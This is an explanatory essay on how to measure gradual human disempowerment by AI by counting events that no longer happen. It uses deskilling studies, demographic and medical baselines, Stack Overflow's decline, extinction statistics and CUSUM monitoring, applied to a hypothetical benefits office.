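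The trial can't rule out a modest decline in detection. For experienced doctors, the odds of detection after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. AI hadn't improved their results either, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it would matter most during an outage, when people have to work without AI at short notice, and much less if an institution took a task back for good.

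Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish result more favourably. In a letter that shares the study's title, they argue that clinicians who hand over part of a task may redirect their attention to other parts, such as examining more of the bowel wall. They think this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is absent or wrong. Three of the Polish study's researchers replied in the same exchange that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning published in October, still relied on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost skill, and treated it as a signal that needs testing.

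Outside medicine, several experiments have found that people do worse immediately after AI help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant then did worse on problems they had to solve alone, and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the help, because people who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask for help.

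Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the rest. The engineers who used AI had learned less of something new, rather than forgotten something they already knew.

The same article describes a 2018 study that is its closest case to the benefits office. The accountants in the study had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A study of one group can't show how common this is, but a decade of use is a more realistic test than a single session.

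*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) compares many of these experiments and concludes that they do not establish durable skill loss. It cites one that found no later decline, and another in which a tutor designed to guide pupils largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI did to their later results. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people can do worse just after losing AI help, but it is much less certain that the loss lasts. An analyst would have to test people to find out whether they have lost a skill they no longer use.

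### Objections to the disempowerment thesis

Some critics reject the question. Chin and colleagues cite an argument from 2021 that we can't lose control because we never had it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, who wrote in 2025 that political systems defy managerial control and that outsiders can only "perturb" them. Chin and colleagues reply that their own concept of control is close to what Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing a system and shaping its conditions. Without such a concept, we couldn't distinguish a government that can steer its economy from one that can't. The objection is still a useful warning about baselines. If caseworkers' overrides never affected who got paid, a fall in overrides would not be a loss of control.

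Owning the machines would give people only limited protection against losing control. If a company replaces its whole workforce with AI, its shareholders still receive the profits and can replace the board. But as the shop owner example shows, ownership preserves influence only as long as owners can understand what the business is doing and act on it, and they may come to depend on AI for both. Ownership also doesn't protect a worker with no shares, who loses her wage and her leverage over her employer even if humans as a group still own everything. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would have less reason to serve people.

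Voting might make up for lost economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. This is a good reply to the claim that a state would neglect citizens whose labour it didn't need. However, pensioners live among workers who pay most of the taxes and expect to retire one day, so pensioners might lose their influence if almost nobody's work mattered. Voting also gives people little control if the ministers they elect can't get the government's software to follow a new policy.

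The most hopeful possibility is that everyone will have a loyal AI delegate. People already get others with more expertise to act for them, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called proxy agency. A good assistant could give everyone the kind of help that only the rich can now afford, which might be a large gain in power by Sen's criterion. But Oberman cites a 2025 study by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner which found that assistants built to empower one person can disempower bystanders.

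Oberman's model also includes an adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing and the index is zero, but the guarantee still shrinks as reliance grows, because the person could not resist if the adviser changed. As Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". Someone who accepts Pettit's criterion will find this decisive, but someone who accepts Sen's may reply that we already trust surgeons and pilots on the same terms, and that the answer is to make delegates accountable. For instance, a person could switch now and then between assistants from two rival suppliers, which would keep the threat of dismissal real as long as she could still tell which was doing the better job.

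## How can events that did not happen be counted?

Researchers count missing events by subtraction:

missing events = expected events − observed events

The observed number comes from a record that other people can check, so disputes about how many events are missing are mostly about the expected number, or baseline.

Suppose claims at the benefits office rise from 10,000 a year to 14,000. If caseworkers still overruled the software in 2% of claims, they would make 280 overrides. They make 90, so 190 are missing. But if a new version of the software makes half as many errors, the office should expect only 140 overrides, so 50 are missing. With the same 90 overrides, the estimated loss is almost four times as large if the software has not improved.

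Errors in the baseline matter more when the expected number is close to the observed one. If an expected count of 280 is 28 too high, correcting it lowers the estimate by 15%, from 190 to 162. If an expected count of 140 is 14 too high, the estimate falls by 28%, from 50 to 36. The number of overrides also varies by chance from year to year, even when the baseline is right.

The office also needs to know how the supplier arrived at "half as many errors". If the figure is based on how rarely caseworkers overrule the software, the reasoning is circular. When caseworkers stopped checking, the software would look more accurate and the expected number of overrides would fall along with the actual number, so no shortfall would appear. The error rate has to come from another source, such as a sample of claims that experienced staff decide without seeing the software's suggestion.

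### Missing women

One way to get a baseline is to use a population that the change has not affected. Around 1990, Sen estimated that more than 100 million women were "missing", mainly in Asia and north Africa, because unequal treatment raised death rates among girls and women there. His baseline was the ratio of men to women in sub-Saharan Africa.

The calculation is simple once someone has chosen an expected ratio of men to women. India's 2001 census counted 495.7 million women and 1.072 men for each woman, or about 531 million men. *A Turning Point in Gender Bias in Mortality?* (Klasen and Wink, 2001) estimated that without discrimination there would have been 0.992 men for each woman. At that ratio, India would have had 535.7 million women, so 40 million were missing.

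Klasen and Wink then repeated the calculation for all the affected countries, using the same census figures with five different baselines. The total ranged from 62 million to 114 million missing women. Much of that range comes from one assumption about the sex ratio at birth. Slightly more boys than girls are born everywhere, and an earlier estimate by the demographer Ansley Coale used a fixed ratio of 1.059 boys per girl. Klasen and Wink argued that the ratio is lower where health is poor, because more male pregnancies there end in miscarriage or stillbirth. With the same table of death rates, the fixed ratio gives 62 million missing women and the adjusted ratio gives 97 million.

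Sen's baseline also has problems. Sub-Saharan Africa had higher birth and death rates than Asia and a lower proportion of boys at birth, all of which affect the ratio of men to women. Because the region is the reference population, it has no missing women by definition, whereas Klasen and Wink's preferred method finds 8.4 million there. The baseline also changes over time. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of men per woman in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 0.980 to 0.987. Using the newer ratio instead of the older one lowers the estimate of India's missing women in 2001 from about 46.5 million to 42.6 million.

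Other disputes have changed the figure even more. *Counting Missing Women* (Ebert, Klasen and Vollmer, 2022) reports that the economist Emily Oster claimed in 2005 that hepatitis B raises the natural proportion of boys, which would have explained 50–70% of the missing women without discrimination. Oster retracted the finding in 2009 after other researchers challenged it.

A related method counts excess deaths among women in a single year. Anderson and Ray used it in 2010, with high-income countries as the reference population, and estimated about 5 million excess deaths in 2000 across India, China and sub-Saharan Africa. But in rich countries, men aged 15 to 29 died at a rate of 1.08 per thousand, compared with 0.42 for women, partly because of accidents, violence and suicide. Applying this ratio to Africa means expecting young women to die much less often than young men, and attributing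 any smaller advantage to discrimination. AIDS makes the problem worse because it killed about four men for every woman in rich countries, but spread through the whole population in sub-Saharan Africa. Using other reference populations, Ebert and colleagues estimated 1.5 to 1.8 million excess deaths.

The observed number can be wrong too. *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China* reports that China's 2000 census implied 12.8 million missing girls among those born since 1980, but that 4.3 million of them were alive and their families had not reported them.

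Even so, all five of Klasen and Wink's baselines show that the number of missing women had risen since the previous round of censuses, that their share of the female population had fallen, and that India, China, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan were among the worst affected. Similarly, an analyst who can't defend any single estimate of missing overrides may be able to show that the number is growing under every reasonable baseline.

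### Missed cancer diagnoses

An analyst can also project a group's own past forward, assuming the earlier pattern would have continued. Burus, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Undiagnosed Cancer Cases in the US*, used this method to estimate how many cancers doctors missed in the first ten months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They fitted a statistical model to monthly diagnosis rates from January 2018 onwards and forecast the rates expected without the pandemic. The model predicted 375.4 diagnoses per 100,000 people from March to December 2020. Doctors made 326.5, or 13% fewer, which implies about 134,000 missed diagnoses (95% prediction interval 113,000 to 157,000).

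This case suits the method well because the disruption was sudden and its date was known. There was no reason to think that cancer itself had become rarer by an eighth within weeks, so the fall was in detection. However, Covid killed many older people, some of whom would otherwise have been diagnosed with cancer that year.

Subtracting recorded events from expected ones becomes unreliable when the gap is small, as two estimates of missing cancer diagnoses in 2021 show. Both used the same American registry programme, which had recorded 825,645 cases that year, and both based their forecasts on trends up to 2019. *COVID-19 and Rates of Cancer Diagnosis in the US* (Burus, Lei and colleagues, September 2024) found that diagnoses were 2.7% below expectation, with about 33,000 missing. *Recovery From COVID-19–Related Disruptions in Cancer Detection* (Kim, Rose and colleagues, October 2024) found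 a shortfall of 0.2%, or 2,764 diagnoses, which was not statistically different from zero.

Burus and colleagues had a baseline of 450.4 diagnoses per 100,000 people and an observed rate of 438.3, while Kim and colleagues had 459.1 and 458.3. The observed rates differed more than the baselines, most likely because registries receive some cases late. Kim and colleagues raised their rates to allow for late reports where they could, and Burus and colleagues describe no such adjustment. In every type of county, Kim and colleagues found rates between 2.3% and 4.9% below expectation, which is hard to reconcile with a national shortfall of 0.2% unless they adjusted the national rate but not the county rates. When a record is completed slowly, its latest period will tend to look as if events are missing, even though some of them will be recorded later.

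A return to the expected rate also doesn't make up for the earlier loss. Diagnoses in 2021 would have been well above normal if doctors had then found all the cancers they missed in 2020. Even on Kim and colleagues' figures, about 128,000 diagnoses were still missing at the end of 2021.

### Missing companies

When a country's own past is a poor guide, the baseline can come from other countries. The number of American companies listed on a major US stock exchange fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,102 in 2012. *The U.S. listing gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015) estimates how many a country like the United States should have. Its model predicts the number of listed companies per million people from a country's income per head and how well its laws protect investors from self-dealing by insiders. For 2012 it predicted about 9,500 companies, about 5,400 more than were listed.

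Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues (2025) extended the estimate to 2023 in *Are there Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* and found that the gap had grown by about a third, from 5,420 companies to 7,162. The gap shrank when measured against simpler baselines. Compared with its own peak in 1996, the United States was short of 3,923 companies in 2012 and 3,710 in 2023. Compared with the average of other developed countries, it was short of 18.1 companies per million people in 2012 and 11.6 in 2023, because that average had fallen from 31.2 to 24.5. Most of that fall came after 2020, and Doidge and colleagues are unsure how much of it comes from late updates to the databases.

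They considered whether the United States had been ahead of a trend that other countries would follow. In that case the gap should have narrowed after 2012, but in their model it widened. The recent fall elsewhere means this explanation could still turn out to be partly right. The model also accounts for only about half of the variation in listings, so the gap also reflects anything else unusual about the United States.

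The size of the gap also depends on what counts as missing. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz attributed 46% of the original gap to companies that had left the exchanges, often because another company had bought them, and 54% to companies that had never joined. When one listed company buys another, a listing disappears but the business is still on the stock market. *Follow the assets* traces businesses through such mergers. The share of eligible firms that were listed fell from 1.3% in 1996 to 0.6% in 2017 by the ordinary count. When firms that had merged into listed companies are included, the share fell only from 2.1% to 1.8%, and there was no statistically significant gap.

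### The Stack Overflow study

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. The AI chatbot ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, could answer many of the same questions in private. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) uses difference-in-differences to estimate how many posts ChatGPT displaced. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

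Suppose, with invented figures, that weekly posts on a website fell from 10,000 before ChatGPT to 6,750 afterwards, while posts on comparison sites fell by 10%, from 1,000 to 900. Without ChatGPT, posts on the website would presumably also have fallen by 10%, to 9,000. The method therefore attributes 2,250 missing posts to ChatGPT, or 25% of the expected number, and excludes the other 1,000 that the website lost.

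Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, a subject in which ChatGPT was then much weaker. In the first version of the paper, they estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 16%. The effect grew over time, and in the version published in 2024 they estimated a fall of about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release.

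This assumes that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow and the comparison sites would have changed at the same rate. That could easily be wrong for any one comparison site. In 2022, for instance, Russia was at war and many of its programmers emigrated. The comparisons with Russian programmers, Chinese programmers and mathematicians are less likely to all be biased in the same direction. The fall was also larger for programming languages on which AI models had more training data, as one would expect if ChatGPT caused it.

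The estimate also assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison sites, which isn't entirely true. Some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, and some students asked ChatGPT about mathematics. Any posts these sites lost to ChatGPT would lower the baseline and make the estimate too small, so the 25% is better read as a minimum.

When no single comparison group is similar enough, a method called synthetic control combines several into a weighted average that matches the affected group's past. Suppose caseworkers in one neighbouring office overrule their software in 3% of claims and those in another do so in 1%. Neither matches the benefits office's past rate of 2%, but an equal mix of the two does. If their rates later change to 2.6% and 0.8%, the mix falls to 1.7%. That implies 238 overrides in the benefits office's 14,000 claims. Only 90 were observed, so 148 are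 missing. The mix should match over several years, because with enough offices to choose from, some combination will match a single year by chance.

### What happened next

Stack Overflow continued to shrink long after the study ended. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives yearly totals of 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. In September 2026, programmers asked 969 questions, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

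The two sources disagree about some months. For December 2025, PPC Land gives 3,314 questions and KIberblick gives 4,166. Both are tiny compared with earlier years, so the baseline matters far more than the count:

| Baseline for September 2026 | Expected questions | Missing questions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014, the site's peak | 207,169 | 206,200 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 | 108,151 |
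| The decline from 2014 to 2022, continued | about 82,000 | about 81,000 |
| September 2025 | 6,040 | 5,071 |

The peak is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of AI, because monthly questions had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Between then and November 2022, questions fell by an average of about 7% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 82,000 questions in September 2026. This projection is crude, since the decline might have sped up or slowed down anyway, but at any plausible pace most of the expected questions are missing.

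### Do fewer questions mean less agency?

For an individual programmer, the change may well be a gain. She used to post her problem and wait for a stranger to reply, perhaps with a rebuke for repeating an earlier question. Now she gets an answer from a chatbot within seconds. If she can judge whether it works, she has more effective power in Sen's sense, although she deals with other people less often. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a senior vice-president of Stack Overflow, who says that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. The company has an interest in this view, but it is right that programmers who turn to a chatbot are still asking questions.

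Evidence also suggests that the earliest losses were mostly routine questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who separated questions on existing topics from those that combined technical topics in new ways. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while new combinations rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Sharma concluded that the space left for people is "where problems haven't been solved before".

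That conclusion looks less secure now, at least for Stack Overflow. If 1,700 questions were an increase of 3.9%, programmers must have been asking more than 40,000 questions of the new kind each month. In September 2026 they asked 969 questions in total. They were probably taking nearly all their new problems somewhere else, since it is hard to believe that they had stopped having any.

Some of the questions no longer posted on Stack Overflow may have gone to other people. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study by Burtch and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. The study came out in 2024, so it can't show whether Reddit was affected later. Nobody outside the AI companies can count the questions that programmers now ask chatbots, so it is difficult to tell how many have moved to chatbots and how many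 no longer arise because an AI system writes the code.

The case for a loss is stronger for programmers as a group. A question on Stack Overflow let other people answer, correct bad answers and vote on the best one, and the result stayed public for the next person. A private conversation with a chatbot does none of this. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the shift to chatbots will limit the open data from which both people and future models can learn. The shift may also be hard to reverse. If chatbots became worse or much more expensive, programmers could return to the website, but they might find few people there to answer them.

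The missing questions are good evidence that programmers rely less on one another in public, but not that they have less control over their work.

### When every group changes at once

Methods that use comparison groups need people whom the change has not reached, or has reached much later. AI makes this difficult because so many people started using it within a few years. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reviews developer surveys in which 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The remaining fifth are a doubtful comparison group because they may work under strict security rules, work on unusual systems or dislike the technology, and any of these could affect how often they ask other people for help.

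The Stack Overflow study would be hard to repeat with the same comparison sites. It relied on Russian and Chinese programmers having little access to a good chatbot and on chatbots being bad at mathematics, and neither is still true.

A comparison group that has also changed will hide part of the loss. Suppose the benefits office takes its baseline from a neighbouring office, where caseworkers also used to overrule 2% of suggestions. The neighbour installs similar software, its caseworkers grow less attentive, and its rate falls to 1%. The benefits office would then expect 140 overrides instead of 280, and would report 50 missing instead of 190. It would get the same result if the software had become twice as accurate. If the neighbour's caseworkers had become as inattentive as its own, the benefits office would find no overrides missing.

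Researchers can compare groups that AI has affected to different degrees, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did with programming languages and as employment studies do with more and less exposed occupations. Such comparisons can show that the more exposed group lost more, but not the loss that both groups shared. If overrides fell by 70% in offices that use the software heavily and by 50% in offices that use it lightly, the comparison measures the difference of 20 percentage points but not the 50% fall common to both.

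An agency that staggers the introduction of software, installing it in half its offices in January and in the rest a year later, can compare the two groups for twelve months. The agency should choose the first offices by lot, because managers who volunteer may have different staff or easier claims. The comparison ends when the second half gets the software, which is too early to detect a loss of skill or attention that takes five years to develop.

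### A baseline that follows the decline

With no other group to compare, an organisation is likely to compare each year with the one before. This works for a sudden stop but hides a gradual decline. Suppose the benefits office decides 14,000 claims every year, the software's error rate doesn't change, and overrides fall by a fifth annually from 280:

| Year | Overrides | Missing compared with the previous year | Missing compared with the original 280 |
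|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 179 | 45 | 101 |
| 3 | 143 | 36 | 137 |
| 4 | 115 | 28 | 165 |
| 5 | 92 | 23 | 188 |

A manager who reads only the annual comparison would see the problem shrink every year. By the fifth year, the report shows only 23 missing overrides, even though caseworkers make about a third as many as they used to.

Forecasting models can lead to the same mistake less obviously. A model fitted to the first four years would project that overrides keep falling by a fifth annually. It would predict 92 for the fifth year, which matches the actual count, so no overrides would appear to be missing. The cancer researchers avoided this because they knew when the pandemic had begun and based their forecasts only on earlier years. Gradual disempowerment has no such date, so an analyst has to decide when the change started. If she picks a year in which caseworkers had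 already begun to check less, the baseline will include part of the loss.

A permanently fixed baseline would have the opposite fault, because the office would count real improvements in the software as missing human acts. To avoid this, the office can adjust the original baseline, but only for things it measures separately from the overrides, such as the number of claims and the software's error rate on a sample that people decide unaided. In the example above, neither changed, so the expected number should have stayed at 280.

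Even a carefully adjusted baseline becomes less reliable with age. After fifteen years, the office might have different benefits, different claimants and no caseworker who had ever decided a claim without software. Applying the 2% baseline to 14,000 suggestions would still give 280 expected overrulings, but the office would have little evidence that people working under those conditions would have overruled that many.

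## How long must a silence last before it is evidence?

Caseworkers can go a while without overruling the software even when they are as alert as ever. If they normally overrule it in 2% of claims, they will go ten claims without an override about 82% of the time. Three hundred claims without one would be hard to explain by chance. The length of silence that counts as evidence depends on how often the act used to happen and how likely anyone was to notice it.

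### No events in n cases

Suppose people perform an act in a share p of cases, and that the cases are independent of one another. The chance that the act is absent from one case is 1 − p, so the chance that it is absent from all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a complete absence is the one at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. The upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

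If an analyst samples 300 claims at the benefits office and finds no overrides, the upper limit on the override rate is 3/300, or 1%. That is half the old rate of 2%, so something has probably changed. If the rate were still 2%, a sample of this size would contain no overrides only 0.2% of the time. But if the old rate had been 0.5%, this would happen 22% of the time without any change, so the result would be weak evidence. The analyst would need about 600 claims without an override to rule out a rate of 0.5%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. An act like Petrov's might be needed only once in several decades, so it could disappear without a silence long enough for anyone to notice.

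Surgeons have made the opposite mistake, treating a short silence as proof of safety. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or to death. But the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, restated the rule by saying that after no events in n patients, it would be quite possible to see three in the next n.

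The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but in office work they often aren't. If one experienced caseworker made most of the 200 overrides and the analyst samples 300 claims from the month she was on leave, the silence reflects her absence. The sample should cover all the staff and the whole year.

The upper limit is also a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye for X-ray scans that is known to cause serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. In their example, a new dye causes none in its first 167 patients, yet the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with what people had reason to believe beforehand. Starting from the old dye's risk, and giving that belief about as much weight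 as data from 28 patients, they estimate the new risk at 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.11%.

When the count is zero, the estimate depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to her earlier belief. Suppose three analysts all expect an override rate of 2% before they see the 300 claims. One gives this belief the weight of 10 past claims, another 100 and another 1,000. After seeing no overrides, they will estimate the rate at about 0.06%, 0.5% and 1.5%. There is no neutral starting point that would settle which weight to use. Winkler and colleagues show that, with no events in ten cases, starting assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral can put the 95% limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%. An analyst who reports a silence should therefore also report what she expected and how firmly.

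### The time since the last one

Often an office has only a list of dates on which something happened, rather than a sample, and the list stops. Biologists have the same problem with rare species, because nobody sees the last individual die. According to *Missing and presumed lost* (Smith and Solow, 2011), biologists used to rely on rules of thumb, such as declaring a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. But the coelacanth, a fish unrecorded for all of human history, turned up alive in 1938.

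In 1993, the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test that takes account of how often people used to see the species. Suppose a record covers a period of length T and contains n sightings, the last of them at time t. If the species is still alive and people see it at a constant rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the record. The chance that one sighting falls before t is t/T, so the chance that all n do is

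p = (t/T)ⁿ

A small p means that a gap this long would be unusual if sightings were continuing at the old rate.

The five modern sightings of the Caribbean monk seal were in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Smith and Solow measure time from the first sighting, which leaves four to count. By 2011, p was (37/96)⁴, or 0.022, low enough for them to conclude that the seal was extinct. By the same formula, p would have first fallen below the conventional 0.05 in 1994, 42 years after the last sighting.

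The benefits office could apply the test to a rare kind of override, such as restoring a payment that the software has stopped. Suppose its record covers 36 months and the last such override came in month 24. If the record contains 12 of these overrides, p is (24/36)¹², or 0.008. If it contains only three, p is 0.30, and the same year of silence is very weak evidence.

The same formula can be solved for the length of silence needed. With 12 overrides in 24 months, p falls below 0.05 after about 7 months without one. With three overrides in the same 24 months, it takes about 41 months, and with 400, the office's usual 200 a year, it takes less than a week. When the old rate is well established, the rule of three applies to time as well as to cases, so a silence becomes evidence once about three events would have been expected. If the rate is estimated from only a few events, the silence has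 to last longer.

All this assumes that events happen at a constant rate. How often people see a species depends on how many animals there are and how hard people look. For overrides, an analyst can allow for a changing workload by measuring time in claims instead of months. A gradual decline in the act itself is a bigger problem, because it bunches events near the start of the record and makes a long gap at the end likely even if the act still happens.

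Solow (1993), in *Inferring extinction in a declining population*, developed a second test, for populations already in decline, and tried it on the black-footed ferret in Wyoming. The record ran for 229 months and contained 28 sightings, the last in month 153. If the sighting rate had been constant, p would be about 0.00001, which looks conclusive. But sightings had become less frequent, and once Solow allowed for that, p was 0.050. For the monk seal, the same allowance raises p from 0.022 to 0.17, although Smith and Solow saw no sign of a decline in sightings in its short record.

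The test for declining populations also misses many real extinctions. Solow simulated records with 20 sightings in which the species went extinct halfway through. The test detected 85% of extinctions when the sighting rate had fallen by about 40% beforehand, but only 32% when it had fallen by 86%. Solow observes that, paradoxically, extinction is easier to detect in a common species than in a rare one.

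This failure matters less for human acts than for ferrets. Suppose caseworkers made nine of the 12 rare overrides in the first year, three in the second and none in the third. If the decline had continued at the same rate, we would expect one override in the third year, with a 37% chance of seeing none. The analyst therefore can't tell from the record whether caseworkers have stopped restoring payments altogether. Most of the decline had happened by the second year, though, and the analyst could have seen it then. A biologist has good reason to care whether any ferrets are left, but with caseworkers it matters more why they no longer make nine such overrides a year than whether they now make one or none.

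### Looking and not finding

Sometimes a silence means only that people haven't looked properly. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail in the Seychelles that nobody saw after 1997, even in exhaustive surveys in 2005 and 2006, until it reappeared in 2014.

Ecologists deal with this by visiting each place several times. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, separate the chance ψ that a species lives at a site from the chance p that one visit detects it if it does. If five visits to a pond find frogs on the second and fourth only, the probability of that history is

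ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p)

If all five visits find nothing, either the frogs were there and every visit missed them, or there were none:

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

The researcher multiplies such terms for all the sites to get the probability of the whole set of results, then chooses the ψ and p that make that probability as large as possible. This works because some sites have at least one detection. The frogs must have been at those sites all along, so the researcher can use the visits that missed them to estimate how easy they are to miss.

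MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on volunteers' records from wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, over an average of nine visits per site. The model estimated that toads lived at 49% of the sites, which implies about four more where nobody had heard them. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, a small frog, the model raised the figure only from 83% to 85%.

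Suppose auditors want to know in how many of 40 benefits offices supervisors still reread refusals. A one-day audit has a 30% chance of finding the practice where it exists, so five audits of the same office will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If 24 offices still have the practice, the auditors will find it in about 20 and wrongly list the other four or so as having dropped it. It would take nine audits per office to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

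The detection probability can also change. If supervisors start recording their comments in a system that auditors rarely open, and the chance of finding the practice in one audit drops to 0.1, five audits will find it in only about 10 of the same 24 offices. The practice would appear to have halved even though no supervisor had given it up. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the model to places that gain or lose a species between survey periods, and warns that ignoring missed detections biases the estimated rate of loss. To use this model, auditors would have to visit each office several times in both periods, because one visit in each period can't distinguish lost practices from missed ones.

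The original model assumes that nobody records a species where it is absent. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) notes that researchers have paid less attention to such false detections. They are a serious problem where a review has become a formality, because an auditor may take a signature as proof that someone read the file. If each audit had a 5% chance of making this mistake, five audits per office would wrongly find the practice in about four of the 16 offices that had dropped it. More audits would increase these errors while reducing the number of missed practices.

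### Slow declines

This kind of monitoring mostly has to catch counts that fall but never reach zero. Whether an analyst can detect a fall depends mainly on how many events she expects. Counts of independent events vary by roughly the square root of their average, so an office that expects 100 overrides will often record 90 or 110 even when nobody's behaviour has changed.

Suppose the expected number E comes from a reliable baseline. The analyst reports a fall if the count is so low that chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time, which means below about E − 1.645√E. If the true rate has fallen by 25%, the average count is 0.75E. For her to have an 80% chance of reporting the fall, known as 80% power, this average must lie about 0.84 of its own standard deviations below the limit:

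E − 1.645√E = 0.75E + 0.84√(0.75E)

The solution is an E of about 90. If the analyst has to estimate the baseline from an earlier period of equal length, that count varies by chance too. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a suitable test, which adds the two counts together and asks whether too few of the events fall in the later period. For the same power, it needs about 172 expected events in each period. Larger and smaller falls require very different numbers:

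| True fall | Expected events, reliable baseline | Time at 200 overrides a year | Expected events per period, estimated baseline | Time per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 weeks | 36 | 2 months |
| 25% | 90 | 5 months | 172 | 10 months |
| 10% | 597 | 3 years | 1,174 | 6 years |

A small office with 20 overrides a year would need ten times as long, or four and a half years, to detect a 25% fall, even with a reliable baseline. These figures are minimums. If overrides come in clusters, for instance because one faulty rule affects many claims, the counts vary more than the calculation allows for, and doubling the variance doubles the number of events required.

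A single year is a risky baseline for the same reason. The English health service once set hospitals targets for reducing MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, based on their number of cases in 2003–04. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe one hospital trust, Taunton and Somerset, that had 37 cases the year before but happened to have only 23 in the baseline year. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the next three years and missed its target each time. If an office took its baseline from a year when caseworkers made unusually many overrides, a return to their usual number the next year would look like a loss.

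The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows when to compare. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, checks continuously instead, by adding up small shortfalls until they are too large to ignore. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give a version for detecting increases. For declines, the signs are reversed:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + k − Yₜ)

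Yₜ is the number of events in month t, and k is a reference value between the normal monthly average λ₀ and the reduced average λ₁ that the office wants to detect. The standard choice is k = (λ₀ − λ₁)/ln(λ₀/λ₁). The score C starts at zero, rises in months when the count is below k and falls in months when it is above. It never drops below zero, so a few years of high counts can't offset a later decline.

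The benefits office normally averages 16.7 overrides a month, and a 25% fall would bring this down to 12.5, so k is about 14.5. Suppose that after such a fall caseworkers make 13, 12, 15, 11, 12, 14, 10 and 12 overrides in successive months. None of these counts is very unusual for the office. But the score after each month is 1.5, 4, 3.5, 7, 9.5, 10, 14.5 and 17, so an alarm set at 15 goes off in the eighth month. That is about the average delay for a fall of this size. With no change in behaviour, the same setting would give a false alarm less than once in 20 years on average. A lower alarm level would catch the decline sooner but give more false alarms.

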